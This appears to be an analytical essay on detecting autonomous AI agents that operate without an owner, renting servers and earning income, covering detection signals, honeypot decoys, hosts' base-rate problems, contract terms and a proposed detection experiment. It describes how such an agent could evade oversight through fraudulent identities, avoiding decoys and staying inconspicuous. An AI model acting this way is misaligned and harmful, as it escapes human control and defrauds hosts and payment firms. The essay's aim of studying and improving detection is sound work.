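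The weak point of an agent without an owner would be identity. Opening accounts usually requires a name, so the agent would have to use somebody else's or invent one. Doing so may be fraud, but honeypots and spam traps can't detect it. Only the host or the payment company could, when the customer signs up or when a card's real owner disputes a charge.

I find the optimistic argument convincing for a large population of agents but much weaker for a single one. Among thousands of copies competing for income, some would probably turn to crime or make mistakes, and an investigator could use shared payment details to trace the rest. One careful agent with low costs might never give anyone a reason to investigate it.

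### Possible new signals

Several signals might help, but each has innocent explanations:

| Signal | Who could see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The web page of a known agent program | Scanners | A tester, researcher or hobbyist |
| Dozens of commands within a second | Cloud companies and victims | Ordinary automation |
| Use of fake passwords from a decoy | Whoever runs the decoy | A researcher studying the decoy |
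| Many identical servers rented together | Hosts | A reseller or a growing company |
| Constant requests to a language model | Hosts | Almost any business that uses AI |
| No person responds to the host's questions | Hosts | A careless or busy customer |

Speed has attracted the most attention. In the CyberStrikeAI intrusion, Elastic recorded 56 calls to Amazon's cloud in 141 milliseconds, far faster than anyone can type. But companies have used equally fast scripts to manage their servers for decades. Speed therefore distinguishes a program from a person, but it doesn't show whether the program belongs to an attacker or a customer. It becomes useful when combined with other evidence, such as a password that the account's owner never uses that way. The Hacker News gives two examples from ARTEX attacks: sign-in attempts exactly one second apart, and an application that grants itself new passwords.

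Decoys for AI agents look more promising. Nobody has a legitimate reason to take a password from a fake tool and log in with it, so there should be few false positives, and the decoy's operator can see from the records what the visitor wanted. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that attacks on AI systems recorded by Amazon's decoys rose by about 800% in six months, though this figure also depends on how many decoys pose as AI systems. If Amazon shared the attacking addresses through Shadowserver, hosts outside its cloud could act on them too. The paying agent would have no reason to touch a decoy.

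The host has only its own signals for detecting that agent, and they are weak because ownerless agents must be rare among customers. Suppose a host has 100,000 servers, of which 20,000 regularly contact a language model, and two of those run an agent without an owner. Investigating all 20,000 would mean bothering 9,999 honest customers for each agent found. The host could narrow the search to customers who also rented several identical servers and gave contact details that don't work. Even then, most of the people it flagged would be innocent, so it should question them and give them a reasonable deadline to reply rather than suspend them.

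A host now has no grounds to end a customer's contract when an agent has done no visible harm. It would help if the host's terms required a named person in charge of every autonomous agent. Some customers would give a false name, but that would itself be grounds to end the contract.

Funders could find out how well the system works before a rogue agent appears. A research group could get consent from managers at a few hosts, without informing the abuse desks, and rent servers for a harmless agent with a spending limit and a person watching it. The agent would do only routine work at first, then guess passwords on the researchers' own honeypots. The group could measure how long each host took to notice, whether a notifier alerted it, and whether anyone realised that the customer was a program.
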